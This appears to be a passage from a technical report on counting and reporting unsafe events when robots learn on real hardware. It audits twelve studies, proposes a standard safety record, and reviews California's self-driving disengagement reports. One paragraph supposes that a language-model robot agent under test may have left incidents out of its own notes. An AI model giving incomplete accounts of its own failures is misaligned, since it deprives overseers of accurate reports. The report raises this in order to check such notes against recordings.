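Comparing two policies on five real manipulation tasks would have taken 500 trials under a fixed plan of 50 trials per policy on each task. The N-SCORE test needed 286 when the scores gave partial credit for progress. When only success or failure was recorded, the most efficient test was STEP, from *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), which needed 376.

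These tests do not apply directly to the episodes of a training run. Snyder and colleagues stress that their method relies on independent trials from an unchanging distribution. Trials of a finished policy can meet these conditions, but each training episode depends on what the robot learned from earlier ones.

Whole training runs can meet the requirement because each one starts afresh. A team could set a cap in advance, such as 60 unsafe events per run, count anything above it as 60, and divide by 60 to get a score between 0 and 1. However, this method can require many runs. If SEVI had 15 events and the baseline 35 in every run, their scores would differ by a third, and the evidence could grow by at most a third with each pair of runs. N-SCORE gives the first pair no weight, so it would need at least 12 pairs, or 72 hours of training. Three pairs were enough for the t-test because it assumes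 normally distributed data and a sample size fixed in advance.

Each extra comparison between methods adds another chance of a false positive. Shithil and Liu's six methods form 15 pairs, and a simple correction divides the permitted 5 per cent error among them, so each comparison needs much stronger evidence. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient procedure for comparing finished policies. When it settles one pair, it passes that pair's share of the permitted error to the remaining pairs, and it directs further trials to policies whose comparisons are still open. It needed up to 50 per cent fewer hardware trials than earlier rigorous methods. A team could choose its next training run the same way, provided each run is an independent fresh start.

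Within a single run, a different sequential method can warn the operator that the robot is getting worse. A *CUSUM chart* keeps a running total of each hour's count minus a reference value, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. Suppose a robot has settled at about 2 falls an hour, the reference value is 3 and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 5. Hourly counts of 2, 4, 6 and 5 give totals of 0, 1, 4 and 6, so the alarm sounds in the fourth hour. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* covers the case where the normal rate is uncertain, and sets the alarm using an upper confidence limit for that rate. This suits a robot with only a few hours of stable operation, where a limit based on the estimated rate alone could cause frequent false alarms.

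## Checking what published studies report and omit

The calculations above require a count of unsafe events, an exposure and a number of training runs, but many papers state only some of these directly. A reader judging a claim of safe learning has to find the others elsewhere in the paper or work them out.

### How to audit a paper

Start by copying out the safety claim in the authors' own words, and note whether it concerns training or the final policy. Then look for eight items:

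1. The definition of an unsafe event. If the paper has none, the rule that ends an episode is often the nearest substitute.
2. The exposure on the robot in steps, episodes and hours. The three figures should agree with each other.
3. The number of training runs per method on the robot. It is often lower than the number in simulation, and a caption may not say which of the two it means.
4. The cumulative count of unsafe events, including those in any initial period of random actions.
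5. A baseline that trained on the same robot, with its own count.
6. The number of human takeovers and manual resets, the reasons for them, and the rule the operator followed.
7. Failures before the counted runs, for example while recording data or tuning.
8. Runs that the authors left out. Gaps in the numbering and phrases such as "in early experiments" are good clues.

Safety information can appear anywhere in a paper, so a reader needs to check more than the results section. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, to walk in about 20 minutes. They mention three relevant details only outside the results. According to the section on the reward, the robot dived forwards onto its head in early experiments because a quick fall counted as forward speed. In the section on actions, they write that they changed the robot's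 default pose because the new one led to fewer failures. In the acknowledgements, they thank a colleague for a protective shell.

A reader needs to search the appendices, footnotes, code and project page as carefully as the main text before calling an item missing. It helps to mark each item as stated, recoverable or absent, because some numbers missing from a paper can be calculated from those it reports.

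### Working out a missing number

*A Walk in the Park* doesn't report how many times the robot fell, but a reader could count the falls from video. An episode ended whenever the robot tilted more than 30° in roll or pitch, and a separate policy then stood it back up. Smith and colleagues write that their project page has videos of all the training on the real robot. They did four runs on foam tiles and apparently one on each of four other surfaces (a mattress, bark, a lawn and a hiking trail). At 20 minutes each, the eight runs would make 2 hours and 40 minutes of video.

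The timings also give a rough upper limit on the number of resets per run. A 20-minute run contained about 17 minutes of data, and compiling the program took about one of the remaining three minutes. If we assume each reset took five seconds, the other two minutes allow about 24 resets.

For an older study, the published totals give a lower limit. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the four-legged Minitaur to walk in about two hours. They report about 400 episodes and 160,000 steps. An episode lasts at most 500 steps and ends early if the robot falls. Without any early endings, 400 episodes would have contained 200,000 steps. Each early ending can remove at most 500 steps, so the number of early endings is at least

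$$\frac{400\times500-160{,}000}{500}=80$$

If falls happened halfway through an episode on average, the number would be about 160. Some early endings may not be falls, since the robot could also run out of floor. Both totals are also rounded, and if there were actually 380 episodes, the minimum would be 60.

The same totals give the robot's operating time. An episode of 500 steps takes 10 seconds, so 160,000 steps take 53 minutes, less than half of the two hours of laboratory time. Eighty falls would be 40 per hour of laboratory time, or 90 per hour of operating time.

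Another paper can sometimes confirm such an estimate. Ha and colleagues report that an earlier system, probably this one, needed more than a hundred manual resets. The extended technical report, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), gives the same numbers of steps, episodes and hours, and warns that too many falls will eventually damage the robot.

### Twelve studies of learning on real robots

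The table below applies the procedure to twelve studies, a hand-picked set. The two walking studies above are well-known early results. Four others, from 2025 and 2026, show current practice:

- Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, present SiLRI, which learns partly from an operator's corrections and imitates them less closely in situations where people act inconsistently. They trained two real arms on eight tasks.
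- Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, start from a policy that imitates 20 demonstrations, keep it fixed, and train a second policy to correct it while a person stands by to take over.
- Wendl and colleagues trained a real race car with SOOPER, the method that hands control to a cautious policy when the cost budget is at risk.
- Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, present RAX, in which a language model writes control programs for a robot and revises them after each attempt. RAX trains no policy, so it is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, but the robot still makes its mistakes on real hardware.

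The remaining six are already familiar. The entries cover the papers and their appendices, not videos or code.

| Study | Training on the robot | Unsafe events on the robot | Safety comparison on the robot | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues, 2018 | One run shown, about 2 hours | Not counted | None | Falls and manual resets |
| Ha and colleagues, 2020 | Three runs of about 1.5 hours on flat ground | Falls counted only in simulation | None | Uses of the stand-up program |
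| Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2020 | Three runs per method | Violations counted | Two of six rival methods | Violations during tuning |
| Smith and colleagues, 2022 | Eight runs of about 20 minutes | Described, not counted | None | Number of falls |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 40 to 65 minutes per task | Not counted | Human share of control, three rival methods | Runs per method, reasons for takeovers |
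| Wendl and colleagues, 2026 | Five runs per experiment | Average cost | No rival method | Collisions, worst run |
| Iavorskaia and colleagues, 2026 | Three runs per method, 20 or 45 minutes each | Not counted | Human share of control, HIL-SERL | Number of takeovers and reasons |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Six tasks, mostly 2 to 6 hours each | Described one by one | None | Total incidents, hours of motion |
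| Lupu and colleagues (Open Ant), 2026 | Five 80-minute runs per algorithm | Damage described, interruptions marked | Two algorithms | Which algorithm was running when the leg broke |
| Shithil and Liu (SEVI), 2026 | Three 3-hour sessions per method | Counted | Five rival methods | Force limit, all failures in preparation |
| Yin and colleagues (WHIRL), 2026 | One run per task and method | Human share of control | One rival method | Takeovers before and after a drop, separately |
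| Deng and colleagues (UniIntervene), 2026 | Three runs per task | Human share of control | HIL-SERL | Takeovers for danger, separately |

Only two of the twelve studies, one by Thananjeyan and colleagues and one by Shithil and Liu, counted unsafe events during training on the robot for each method they compared there. The twelve were picked by hand, so they can show what the reporting gaps look like but not how common they are across the field. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues also counted collisions on a real arm, and including their study instead of the Open Ant study would have raised the count to three. Estimating how common the gaps are would require selecting papers by a fixed rule and auditing all of them.

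### Learning curves without falls

The most familiar gap is a learning curve published without any measure of safety during training. Smith and colleagues plot walking speed over time but describe falls only in words, saying that the robot fell "much less frequently" on the mattress than on flat ground. Each fall triggered a reset, so the training program must have registered it, and the fall counts probably existed.

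Their overview of earlier research has the same gap. It compares nine studies by robot, type of action, resets, terrain, number of samples and hours of training, but has no column for falls or damage. Haarnoja and colleagues' Minitaur needed two hours of training, while an A1 needed about one hour in *DayDreamer* (2022) and 20 minutes in *A Walk in the Park*. Training time dropped sixfold in four years, but the overview doesn't show whether the number of falls did too. It may have, since faster learners fell less in Bohlinger and Peters' simulations. The overview lists "None" under resets for *DayDreamer*, but, as with the Minitaur's stand-up program, this doesn't show how often the robot fell.

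This gap makes it hard to choose between methods for the same job. Zhao and colleagues (SiLRI) and Shithil and Liu (SEVI) both trained a real arm to insert a USB connector. Their set-ups differ, but a laboratory could still compare their success rates and training times. It could not compare their safety, because Shithil and Liu report 15 unsafe events per session and Zhao and colleagues report no count. Zhao and colleagues limited how far the arm could move in each direction for safety, but did not limit its rotation. They do not report how often the arm reached those limits or pressed too hard.

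### Strong evidence in simulation, weaker evidence on the robot

In simulation, Wendl and colleagues compare SOOPER with three other methods on five tasks, with five runs each. For each method they report the largest cost measured at any point in training, where each measurement is an average over a batch of episodes. This measure is demanding because a good final policy cannot offset high costs early in training.

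SOOPER was the only method trained on the real car, so the evidence that it is safer than its rivals comes from simulation. The hardware results support only the narrower claim that the average cost stayed within the budget.

That cost cannot be converted into a number of collisions, because one fast crash can add as much to it as several gentle bumps, and leaving the arena also adds to it. The appendix describes a second experiment on the car, in which SOOPER started from a policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of real driving. The paper does not report whether the car hit anything in those ten minutes. The policy driving the car during that time was meant to be cautious, so there may have been few or no collisions.

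The number of runs also often drops when a study moves from simulation to hardware. Haarnoja and colleagues compare algorithms on simulated benchmarks with five runs each and show the range between the best and the worst. For the real Minitaur, they show a single learning curve, so readers can't check whether that run was typical.

Readers can also infer too much from a shaded band around a curve. Zhao and colleagues had a skilled and an unskilled operator each supervise one training run per method on a task where the arm pushes a T-shaped block. They plot the mean of the two runs with a confidence interval. The skilled operator needed 99 steps to complete the task and the unskilled one needed 125. The band therefore reflects both chance and the operator's skill, and two runs are too few to separate them. For most other tasks, the paper does not state how many runs each curve represents.

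### The same percentage under different rules

Four of the studies report the share of steps under human control. Their operators followed very different rules:

| Method | When a person takes over |
|---|---|
| WHIRL | The robot is about to leave the workspace or drop the object |
| Res-HIL | The motion is likely to cause failure, damage or a departure from the task that the robot cannot recover from |
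| SiLRI | For the whole of the first 3 to 5 episodes, then mainly after repeated mistakes |
| UniIntervene | Mostly when the robot may become unsafe, since software handles stalled progress |

SiLRI's rule for when the operator intervenes is the furthest from a safety measure. When the arm first goes badly off course, the operator should leave it alone until the episode times out. If this happens twice in the same place, the operator steps in earlier in the next episode. After five failed episodes in a row, the operator does the whole task once. Zhao and colleagues have a good reason for the rule, because they found that too much help makes the policy depend on people. They also concede that nobody can follow it strictly while operating the arm. But under this rule, a low share of human control can mean that the operator watched the robot go wrong without stepping in.

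The rule also affects the shape of the curve, because a person controls every step of the first few episodes. Every method therefore starts at 100 per cent, and part of the later decline happens only because that phase ends. The published curves average each episode with the nine before it, so the opening phase affects them for up to 14 episodes.

Studies also differ in how they calculate the percentage of steps under human control. Zhao and colleagues calculate a percentage for each episode and then average the percentages, while Yin and colleagues add up the steps across episodes first. If a person controls all of a 10-step episode and none of a 90-step episode, the first method gives 50 per cent and the second gives 10 per cent.

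Differences like these may help explain why studies disagree. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, HG-DAgger, which only imitates demonstrations and corrections, needed about as little human control as the reinforcement learning methods, or less. They write that this contradicts the papers that introduced two of those methods, HIL-SERL and ConRFT. They attribute the contradiction to their larger workspace, where objects moved by up to 30 cm instead of less than 10 cm, giving reinforcement learning more to explore. The takeover rule may also be a cause.

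Iavorskaia and colleagues plot the share of human control but not the number of takeovers, so human control for 10 per cent of a 45-minute run could be one takeover of four and a half minutes or 90 takeovers of three seconds each. Res-HIL also subtracts a penalty from the reward for the last three actions before a takeover, so the learner trains directly on the events used to evaluate it. This may well make the robot safer, but it makes an independent count of collisions or hard contacts more valuable.

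### When "success" includes damage

Definitions of success vary too, and a loose one can hide unsafe behaviour. In one of Iavorskaia and colleagues' tasks, an arm has to fit a lid into an opening one edge at a time. Pushing the lid straight through could damage the parts, so they count that as a failure. By this standard HIL-SERL succeeded in 84 per cent of the final tests, compared with 100 per cent if pushing the lid through had counted as success.

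The researchers tested each policy from 50 starting positions and repeated the training three times, for a total of 150 attempts. The 16 percentage points therefore represent about 24 attempts in which the arm forced the lid through. A paper using the looser definition would have reported a perfect score and no problem. The number of forced lids during training is unknown for both methods. It is also unclear whether the training reward followed the strict rule. If it did not, HIL-SERL may have learned to force the lid because that earned the full reward.

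Zhao and colleagues changed the definition in another way. They write that earlier studies counted an episode as a success even if a person had helped, whereas they count only successes achieved without help. This describes the robot's own ability better, but it also links two of their three curves, because any takeover now turns a success into a failure. A rising success rate and a falling share of human control are therefore partly the same result, not two separate pieces of evidence.

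### Incidents told as stories

Huang and colleagues describe what went wrong on their robots in more detail than most, including information that a bare count would omit. On a Franka arm, the elbow hit a camera, the gripper dragged a board across the table while lifting a jammed peg, and the hand swept into a tower of wooden blocks. On a two-armed robot with wheels, the base swung into a cabinet. They also explain what changed afterwards. For example, the language model restricted the arm to ordinary postures after the camera collision and checked the space around the base before every later move.

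But the paper doesn't give the hours of operation needed to calculate an incident rate. The sessions for the five tasks on the Franka total about 18 hours, so three incidents would be one every six hours. For much of that time, the arm stood still while the language model planned what to do next. The first successful attempt to put a banana in an air fryer took about 75 minutes, with the robot in use for only 3 of them, and the first rebuild of the block tower took 27 minutes, with the robot in use for 9. The rate during operation must therefore be higher than one incident every six hours.

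The list may also be incomplete. Huang and colleagues report every reset and intervention in the language model's notes, but the system under test wrote those notes and may have left some out. A person could check the notes against the study's camera recordings, which have a timestamp on each frame.

Vague words cause a smaller version of the same problem. Ha and colleagues write that the Minitaur "often" got tangled in its cables, but "often" could mean twice a day or twice a minute.

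### Omission and selective reporting

These gaps are not evidence that anyone hid a bad result. To call an omission selective reporting, a reader needs evidence that the researchers measured something and left it out, or changed a measure after seeing the results. Such evidence could come from an earlier version of the paper, a preregistered plan, or code that logs a quantity missing from the paper.

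*Res-HIL* comes closest in this sample. Iavorskaia and colleagues plot the share of human control for the two peg-in-hole tasks and write that they observed "a similar tendency" in the other task configurations, so they had results that they did not show. Nothing suggests that they chose the two plots because these looked best. HIL-SERL never learned either version of the cable task, so its operator probably had to help throughout, and plots for that task would have made Res-HIL look better still. They disclose that they observed more than they plotted, and a reader can ask them for the rest.

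Smith and colleagues also report that one default pose led to fewer failures than another, but they don't give the numbers. Nothing in the paper depends on the size of that difference, so they had little to gain by omitting it. The missing numbers matter mainly to readers who want to know how many times the robot fell before the eight published runs began.

*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* has small gaps in its trial reports. Huang and colleagues mention 12 trials of a task in which the robot finds a cube under a cup, but describe only 11. In the air fryer task, they ran the finished program nine times. Four runs succeeded without help, three needed help or a restart, and one ended when the arm hit the camera. The summary gives no outcome for the remaining run, run 3. These gaps are more likely oversights than concealment, since the paper describes a collision and several failures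 in detail.

A new definition is not suspicious in itself. Zhao and colleagues use a stricter rule for success than earlier papers, but they say so and apply it to every method. Iavorskaia and colleagues report HIL-SERL's score under both rules. A change that favoured the authors and appeared without explanation between two versions of the same paper would be a warning sign.

### Why the numbers are missing

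Limited robot time is the reason authors give most clearly for omitting experiments. Iavorskaia and colleagues left out two recent methods similar to their own because these appeared shortly before submission, leaving no time to reproduce them on the robot. Their protocol trains each method three times on each task. Each run takes 20 minutes on the easiest task and 45 on each of the other four, so training one method takes ten hours before any testing. For the same reason, they tested the separate parts of Res-HIL only on the easiest task.

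Haarnoja and colleagues used simulation partly because it let them collect more data and measure things the real robot's sensors could not. This explains why they tested resistance to sideways pushes of known force in simulation. It does not explain a missing fall count, because someone had to pick the robot up after each fall and could have counted.

Page limits may partly explain omissions in short conference papers, although reporting a total takes only one line. They cannot explain much in a paper like Huang and colleagues', which has more than 75 pages.

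Studies often omit safety measurements because they address a different question. Smith and colleagues studied how quickly a robot can learn to walk, and Zhao and colleagues aimed to make better use of imperfect human help. Haarnoja and colleagues wanted an algorithm that needs little data and little tuning, and they name the reliance on manual resets and the lack of a safety layer as two of the most critical problems left to solve. These papers don't claim that training was safe, so the omission leaves no claim unsupported. But it would be a mistake to cite them as evidence that training on a real robot is safe just because the robot learned quickly and the paper mentions no serious accident.

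## Writing a safety record that others can compare

Many of the gaps in published studies would close if teams filled in the same short form whenever they trained a robot. This report proposes the ten fields below, drawn from the practices discussed so far. They are not an established standard, and no one has tried them as a set.

### Ten fields

| Field | What the team writes down | Why it matters |
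|---|---|---|
| Event definitions | Quantity, threshold, sensor, merging rule, and the date the team fixed them | Another laboratory can reproduce a count only with the same rule |
| Exposure | Operating hours, hours including resets, steps and episodes for each run | Operating hours help to compare methods, and total hours help to plan staff |
| Counts by event type | A separate count of each type for each run | A falling total can hide a rise in the most harmful type |
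| Cumulative curves | Events against operating hours, one line per run, above a success curve | Readers can see when events happened and whether the robot was learning |
| Interventions by reason | Takeovers by people and by software, manual resets and stops | Many interventions have nothing to do with danger |
| Pretraining failures | Unsafe events while collecting data, tuning and running pilots | A laboratory that starts from scratch may have to repeat them |
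| Damage | Broken or worn parts, repair time and downtime | Counts don't show how much harm the events did |
| Baselines | The same fields for every method that trained on the robot | A count is high or low only in comparison with another |
| Exclusions | Every run the team started, and the reason for leaving any out | Dropping one bad run can halve an average |
| Raw logs | Time-stamped events, sensor signals and video | Other people can recount the events under a different definition |

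A team should write "none" in a field if it checked and found nothing, and "not recorded" if nobody checked. Readers easily mistake a blank field for "none".

The event log can be a plain table with one row per event. This invented extract is from a robot arm:

| Run | Operating time | Event | Peak force | In control | Incident | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0:41:07 | Excess force | 46 N | Learning policy | 14 | None |
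| 2 | 0:41:08 | Protective stop | 31 N | Robot's controller | 14 | Manual, 50 s |
| 2 | 0:58:30 | Keep-out entry | 3 N | Recovery policy | 15 | None |

A short program can turn a log like this into the counts by type and the cumulative curves. The first two rows have the same incident number because they belong to one accident. The third row records a violation while the recovery policy was in control, which a team would want to know before trusting that policy.

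### The form filled in for SEVI

Shithil and Liu's study of SEVI, the method that learned to insert a USB connector, reports more about safety on hardware than most studies do, so it is a good test of what the form adds. The entries come from the paper and its supplement, not from the project's website.

| Field | Entry for SEVI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Event definitions | Excessive contact force or entry into a keep-out region, labelled by a person | Partial: no force limit and no boundaries for the regions |
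| Exposure | Three sessions of three hours | Partial: no operating hours, steps or episodes |
| Counts by event type | Average of 15 per session, standard deviation 4 | Partial: both types together, no count for each session |
| Cumulative curves | | Missing |
| Interventions by reason | Rate of software takeovers during one session | Partial: no human takeovers, manual resets or stops |
| Pretraining failures | 50 failed attempts for setting the thresholds | Partial: no total |
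| Damage | | Missing |
| Baselines | Five other methods, three sessions each | Filled in, with the same gaps as SEVI's own counts |
| Exclusions | | Missing |
| Raw logs | | Missing |

Only one field is complete. Five are partial and four are empty.

Shithil and Liu define safety events less precisely than success. They count an insertion as successful when the tool at the end of the arm is within 2 mm of its target sideways, 5 mm vertically and 0.15 radians (about 9°) in angle. Neither part of their safety definition has a numerical threshold.

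Readers can calculate an upper limit on exposure. The arm acts ten times a second, and an episode lasts at most 120 steps, or 12 seconds. Three hours of uninterrupted motion would therefore be 108,000 steps, or 900 full-length episodes. The paper does not state whether the three hours include resets. If they do, the arm took fewer steps. If resets took up a third of each session, SEVI had 7.5 unsafe events per operating hour instead of 5.

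The team could probably fill in several of the empty fields from data it already has. Someone marked the first moment of failure in each recording, which is most of the data needed for a cumulative curve. The paper plots one SEVI session over time, but the plot shows the success rate, software takeovers and cycle time, not the unsafe events. Shithil and Liu also write that they counted the recovery policy's interventions over every session, but their results tables omit these counts.

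A complete record would also give the arm's total number of unsafe events. The supplement describes a further experiment on the USB task, with two kinds of recovery behaviour and two rules for triggering it. Each of the four combinations had three runs, with averages of 32, 16, 33 and 15 unsafe events per run. If these runs were separate from the main comparison, they add 288 unsafe events to the roughly 670 that the six methods caused there. Shithil and Liu call the supplementary runs "evaluation runs" and don't state how long they lasted, so readers can't calculate a rate.

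### What earlier proposals cover

Researchers have already proposed parts of such a record. The simulated tasks of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues are a good model for counting violations by type. Each robot has its own list of limits, which for the humanoid covers joint angles, joint speeds, upright posture, force on the feet, and force on the head and torso in a fall. A single setting between 0 and 1 makes the limits stricter or looser, so researchers can see how the number of violations changes. A team with a real robot can likewise use its logged forces to count violations under stricter and looser force limits.

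Their proposal has no fields for hardware work such as rescues and repairs, because a simulated robot doesn't need them. It also assumes a lot of data. Each run lasted 30,000 episodes, which at 12 seconds an episode would be 100 hours of motion. But their paper does give a good reason to log software interventions. They warn that a learned controller may come to rely on the safety program around it, and that it needs to learn the limits itself.

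Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, compared seven safe-learning methods on simulated robots with TRPO, a standard algorithm without a safety mechanism. They measure final reward, final cost and the cost rate over training, the three quantities that Ray and colleagues had recommended, and divide each by TRPO's result:

$$\text{reward score}=\min\left(\frac{R}{R_{\text{TRPO}}},\,1\right)\qquad \text{cost score}=\frac{C}{C_{\text{TRPO}}}\qquad \text{cost-rate score}=\frac{\rho}{\rho_{\text{TRPO}}}$$

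Here $R$, $C$ and $\rho$ are a method's reward, cost and cost rate. A cost-rate score of 0.3 means that the method had 30 per cent of TRPO's cost per step during training. GUARD uses these scores to put its 72 tasks on one scale, just as Ray and colleagues divide by PPO's results to compare different tasks.

These scores would be poor replacements for counts on a real robot. SEVI had 15 unsafe events, and the same learner without its safety part had 56, a ratio of 0.27. A method with 1500 events against 5600 would have the same ratio but cost much more in repairs. To compute the ratio, a team must also train the unsafe method on its robot, and with three runs the denominator is very uncertain. For the reward score, Zhao, Sun and colleagues shift all rewards according to the lowest value in the experiment when rewards are negative, so adding one very bad method can change the scores of the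 others.

GUARD's training schedule shows why pretraining needs its own field. Two of the methods run as plain TRPO for the first third of training to collect data for their safety critic. This does no harm in a simulator, but in a three-hour session on the USB arm, the arm would run unprotected for an hour. It averaged about 19 unsafe events an hour without a safety component, so the warm-up alone could cause more unsafe events than SEVI did in a whole session. A hardware record should count these events as part of the run or list them under pretraining failures.

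Methods for evaluating finished policies, such as the sequential tests of Snyder and colleagues, account for uncertainty more carefully than either benchmark does, but they don't cover harm done during learning.

The broadest proposal comes from research on self-driving cars. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, recommend an *evaluation contract*, a written statement of what has to be true before operating data can support a comparison. The evaluator starts from the claim, then states:

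1. how the recorded event relates to the ability in the claim
2. the exposure
3. the conditions to which the claim applies
4. how events get into the data
5. who has access to the data and who chose the comparison.

The RAVE checklist for studies of self-driving crashes recommends matching crash data and exposure by location, road type and operating conditions.

The contract is a set of principles, and Lin and colleagues leave the practical protocols to future work. It is also meant for systems already in use, so it does not specifically cover failures before the count begins. But it suggests a useful heading for the ten fields, with one line each for the claim, the conditions and the people who labelled the events. Readers need the conditions because a fall count from a foam floor may not apply to concrete. The team that developed a method usually also decides which contacts were violations,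 so the record should show who did the labelling.

### California's experiment with compulsory counts

California has already tried compulsory intervention counts for self-driving cars. From 2014, companies testing these cars on its public roads had to file a yearly report of their mileage and every *disengagement*. The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as switching off the self-driving mode because of a detected failure, or because safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control".

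The rule's definition did not explain "immediate" or "safe operation", as *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out, and companies interpreted it differently. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), some left out driver takeovers that they considered unnecessary. Waymo wrote in its 2016 report that it set its thresholds conservatively and then used its own evaluation process to identify disengagements that might matter for safety. Its reportable disengagements fell from 341 in 424,331 miles to 124 in 635,868 miles, or from 0.8 to 0.2 per thousand miles. This drop is evidence of improvement only if the evaluation process stayed the same.

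Apple's disengagement figures show how much a definition can matter. According to the news site AppleInsider, Apple explained in a letter to the regulator that until June 2018 it counted every takeover by a driver and every return of control by the software. From July, it reported only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation.

| Period | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
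|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | 76,557 | 0.3 |
| July to November 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | 2,005 |

The rate dropped by a factor of about 6,200. The cars may have improved too, but the published figures don't show by how much, because they omit the number of important disengagements in the first period. A laboratory that changes its definition can avoid this problem by applying both the old and new definitions to the same recordings.

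A count of zero could be just as hard to interpret. *Autonomous Vehicles*, an early analysis of the reports, notes that Tesla declared no disengagements in the first round and supplied no other data. Without the mileage, readers could not tell whether the cars had driven without trouble or had hardly driven.

Drivers were another source of variation. RAND's *The New AV Challenge* (2018) called disengagements an imperfect measure because drivers differ in their aversion to risk and receive different instructions from their companies. Routes and conditions also differed, so a company that started testing in heavy rain could expect more disengagements even if its software was improving.

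The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acknowledged these limits in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), saying that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". They left out private roads, simulation, testing in other states and any service running under a deployment permit. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog still compared the 2025 figures for Waymo, Zoox and Nuro, and concluded that they gave no reason for confidence in a planned robotaxi with Nuro's technology.

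Some critics thought the reports did harm. Brad Templeton argued in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019) that the public needs to know how safe the testing is, but disengagements measure the quality of the prototype. He also thought the metric pushed companies towards unsafe behaviour. A test driver who knows that each takeover will be reported publicly has a reason to wait longer before taking over.

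California abolished disengagement reports on 28 April 2026. The California DMV concluded in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, although its text mentions only failures and safety. If the DMV read its own rule more broadly than the wording suggests, it is not surprising that companies disagreed about what to count.

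The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the main reports that replaced them:

| Report | What counts |
|---|---|
| Braking event | A test car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 s and slows by 3 m/s or more, on a road with a limit of at least 35 mph |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it |
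| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably |
| Miles travelled | All testing and deployment |
| Crashes | All permits, in the federal format |

The braking event is the biggest improvement because it is defined by a measured quantity, a threshold and a minimum duration, so a program can detect it without human judgement. Immobilisation reports must include how many minutes the car was stuck, a simple measure of severity. The system-failure report still depends on judgement. If a driver takes over because the car starts to turn at a dangerous moment, one company might call that a malfunction and another might not.

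The report format has improved too. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021), in *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, had to convert the old reports by hand before anyone could analyse them, which they call cumbersome and time-consuming. Under the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies now use fixed spreadsheet templates. Monthly reports began only on 26 August 2026, so it is too early to know whether the new counts are more consistent between companies.

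### How a laboratory differs from a road

California's experience applies only partly to robot training, mainly because laboratories have more control over the conditions. A laboratory can train two methods on the same robot and task, on alternate days, with the same operator, whereas no regulator could make two companies drive the same streets in the same traffic. Laboratories may also find it easier to publish their recordings, since a video of a robot arm and a circuit board rarely shows passers-by.

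Road testing involves far more exposure than robot training. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California in the last year of disengagement reports, whereas SEVI trained for nine hours. A learning robot also changes from minute to minute, so an annual average would obscure most of what happens in training, though it may be adequate for a car with occasional software updates.

Takeovers also serve a different purpose in road testing than in the laboratory. A test driver should take over at the slightest doubt because other people are on the road, but a laboratory operator may let an arm miss its target so that the robot learns from the failure.

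### Objections to a standard record

Each team states its own thresholds on the form, because robots and tasks differ too much for a common set. A force of 40 N may be harmless to a large arm but ruin a surgical one. Teams can still use the same form, just as papers can all report a robot's size even though the sizes differ.

A more serious worry is that teams will try to lower a published count without making training safer. A team could slow the robot down, raise the force limit, or tell the operator to grab the controls early. The form would show a slower rise in the success curve in the first case, a later date on the definition in the second, and more takeovers for danger in the third. Readers could not tell from the form that a team had tried three tasks and published the one with the fewest accidents, unless the team listed the other two under exclusions. This risk would grow if conferences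 or funders started to reward low counts.

Careful reporters may also look worse than careless ones. Apple's broad definition of a disengagement made its cars look like they could be the worst in California, while Tesla reported no disengagements. The same can happen in a laboratory even when teams use the same definition. Suppose team A has 20 unsafe events and detects 95 per cent of them, while team B has 30 and detects half. Team A publishes 19 and team B 15, so the more dangerous robot appears safer.

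Each team can correct for this with an audit, in which an outsider checks a random sample of its video to estimate the share of events its detector catches. Dividing each team's count by that share gives 20 events for team A and 30 for team B. The estimate will be rough when events are rare, but even a rough one would reverse the ranking here. Reviewers can help by treating "not recorded" as missing data, not as zero.

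The last objection is that logging takes time. Most of that time goes into checking events, since a program can record most of the fields with little extra work. At two minutes per event, checking would take half an hour for a SEVI session with 15 events and almost two hours for a session without the safety part, with 56 events. Two hours is a real burden on top of three hours of training. Storage is less of a problem. The USB arm's two cameras produce images of 128 by 128 pixels ten times a second. Without compression, that is about 11 GB per session and 190 GB for all 18 sessions in the main comparison, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

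Lin and colleagues warn that information about exposure and failures may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. A team with too little time for all ten fields should therefore save the raw signals and video first, since it can work out most of the counts later. In the paper, the team should prioritize the event definition, the operating hours and the count for each run. These take only a few lines, and the other fields are hard to use without them.

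### What the record makes comparable

The strongest comparison is between methods run on the same rig. Several teams could send their learning programs to a single laboratory, whose staff would run them in random order on the same robot with the same event detector. Differences in event counts would then mostly reflect the methods and chance, rather than the hardware or the labelling. The result would hold for that robot and task, and repeating the comparison on a second rig could test whether it holds elsewhere.

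Similar studies from different laboratories can also be worth combining, provided that each one ran both the new method and the baseline. The right quantity to combine is the reduction within each laboratory. Adding up the raw events can give the wrong answer, as in this invented example:

| Laboratory | New method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| First, difficult task | 90 events in 9 hours (10 an hour) | 60 events in 3 hours (20 an hour) |
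| Second, easy task | 3 events in 3 hours (1 an hour) | 18 events in 9 hours (2 an hour) |
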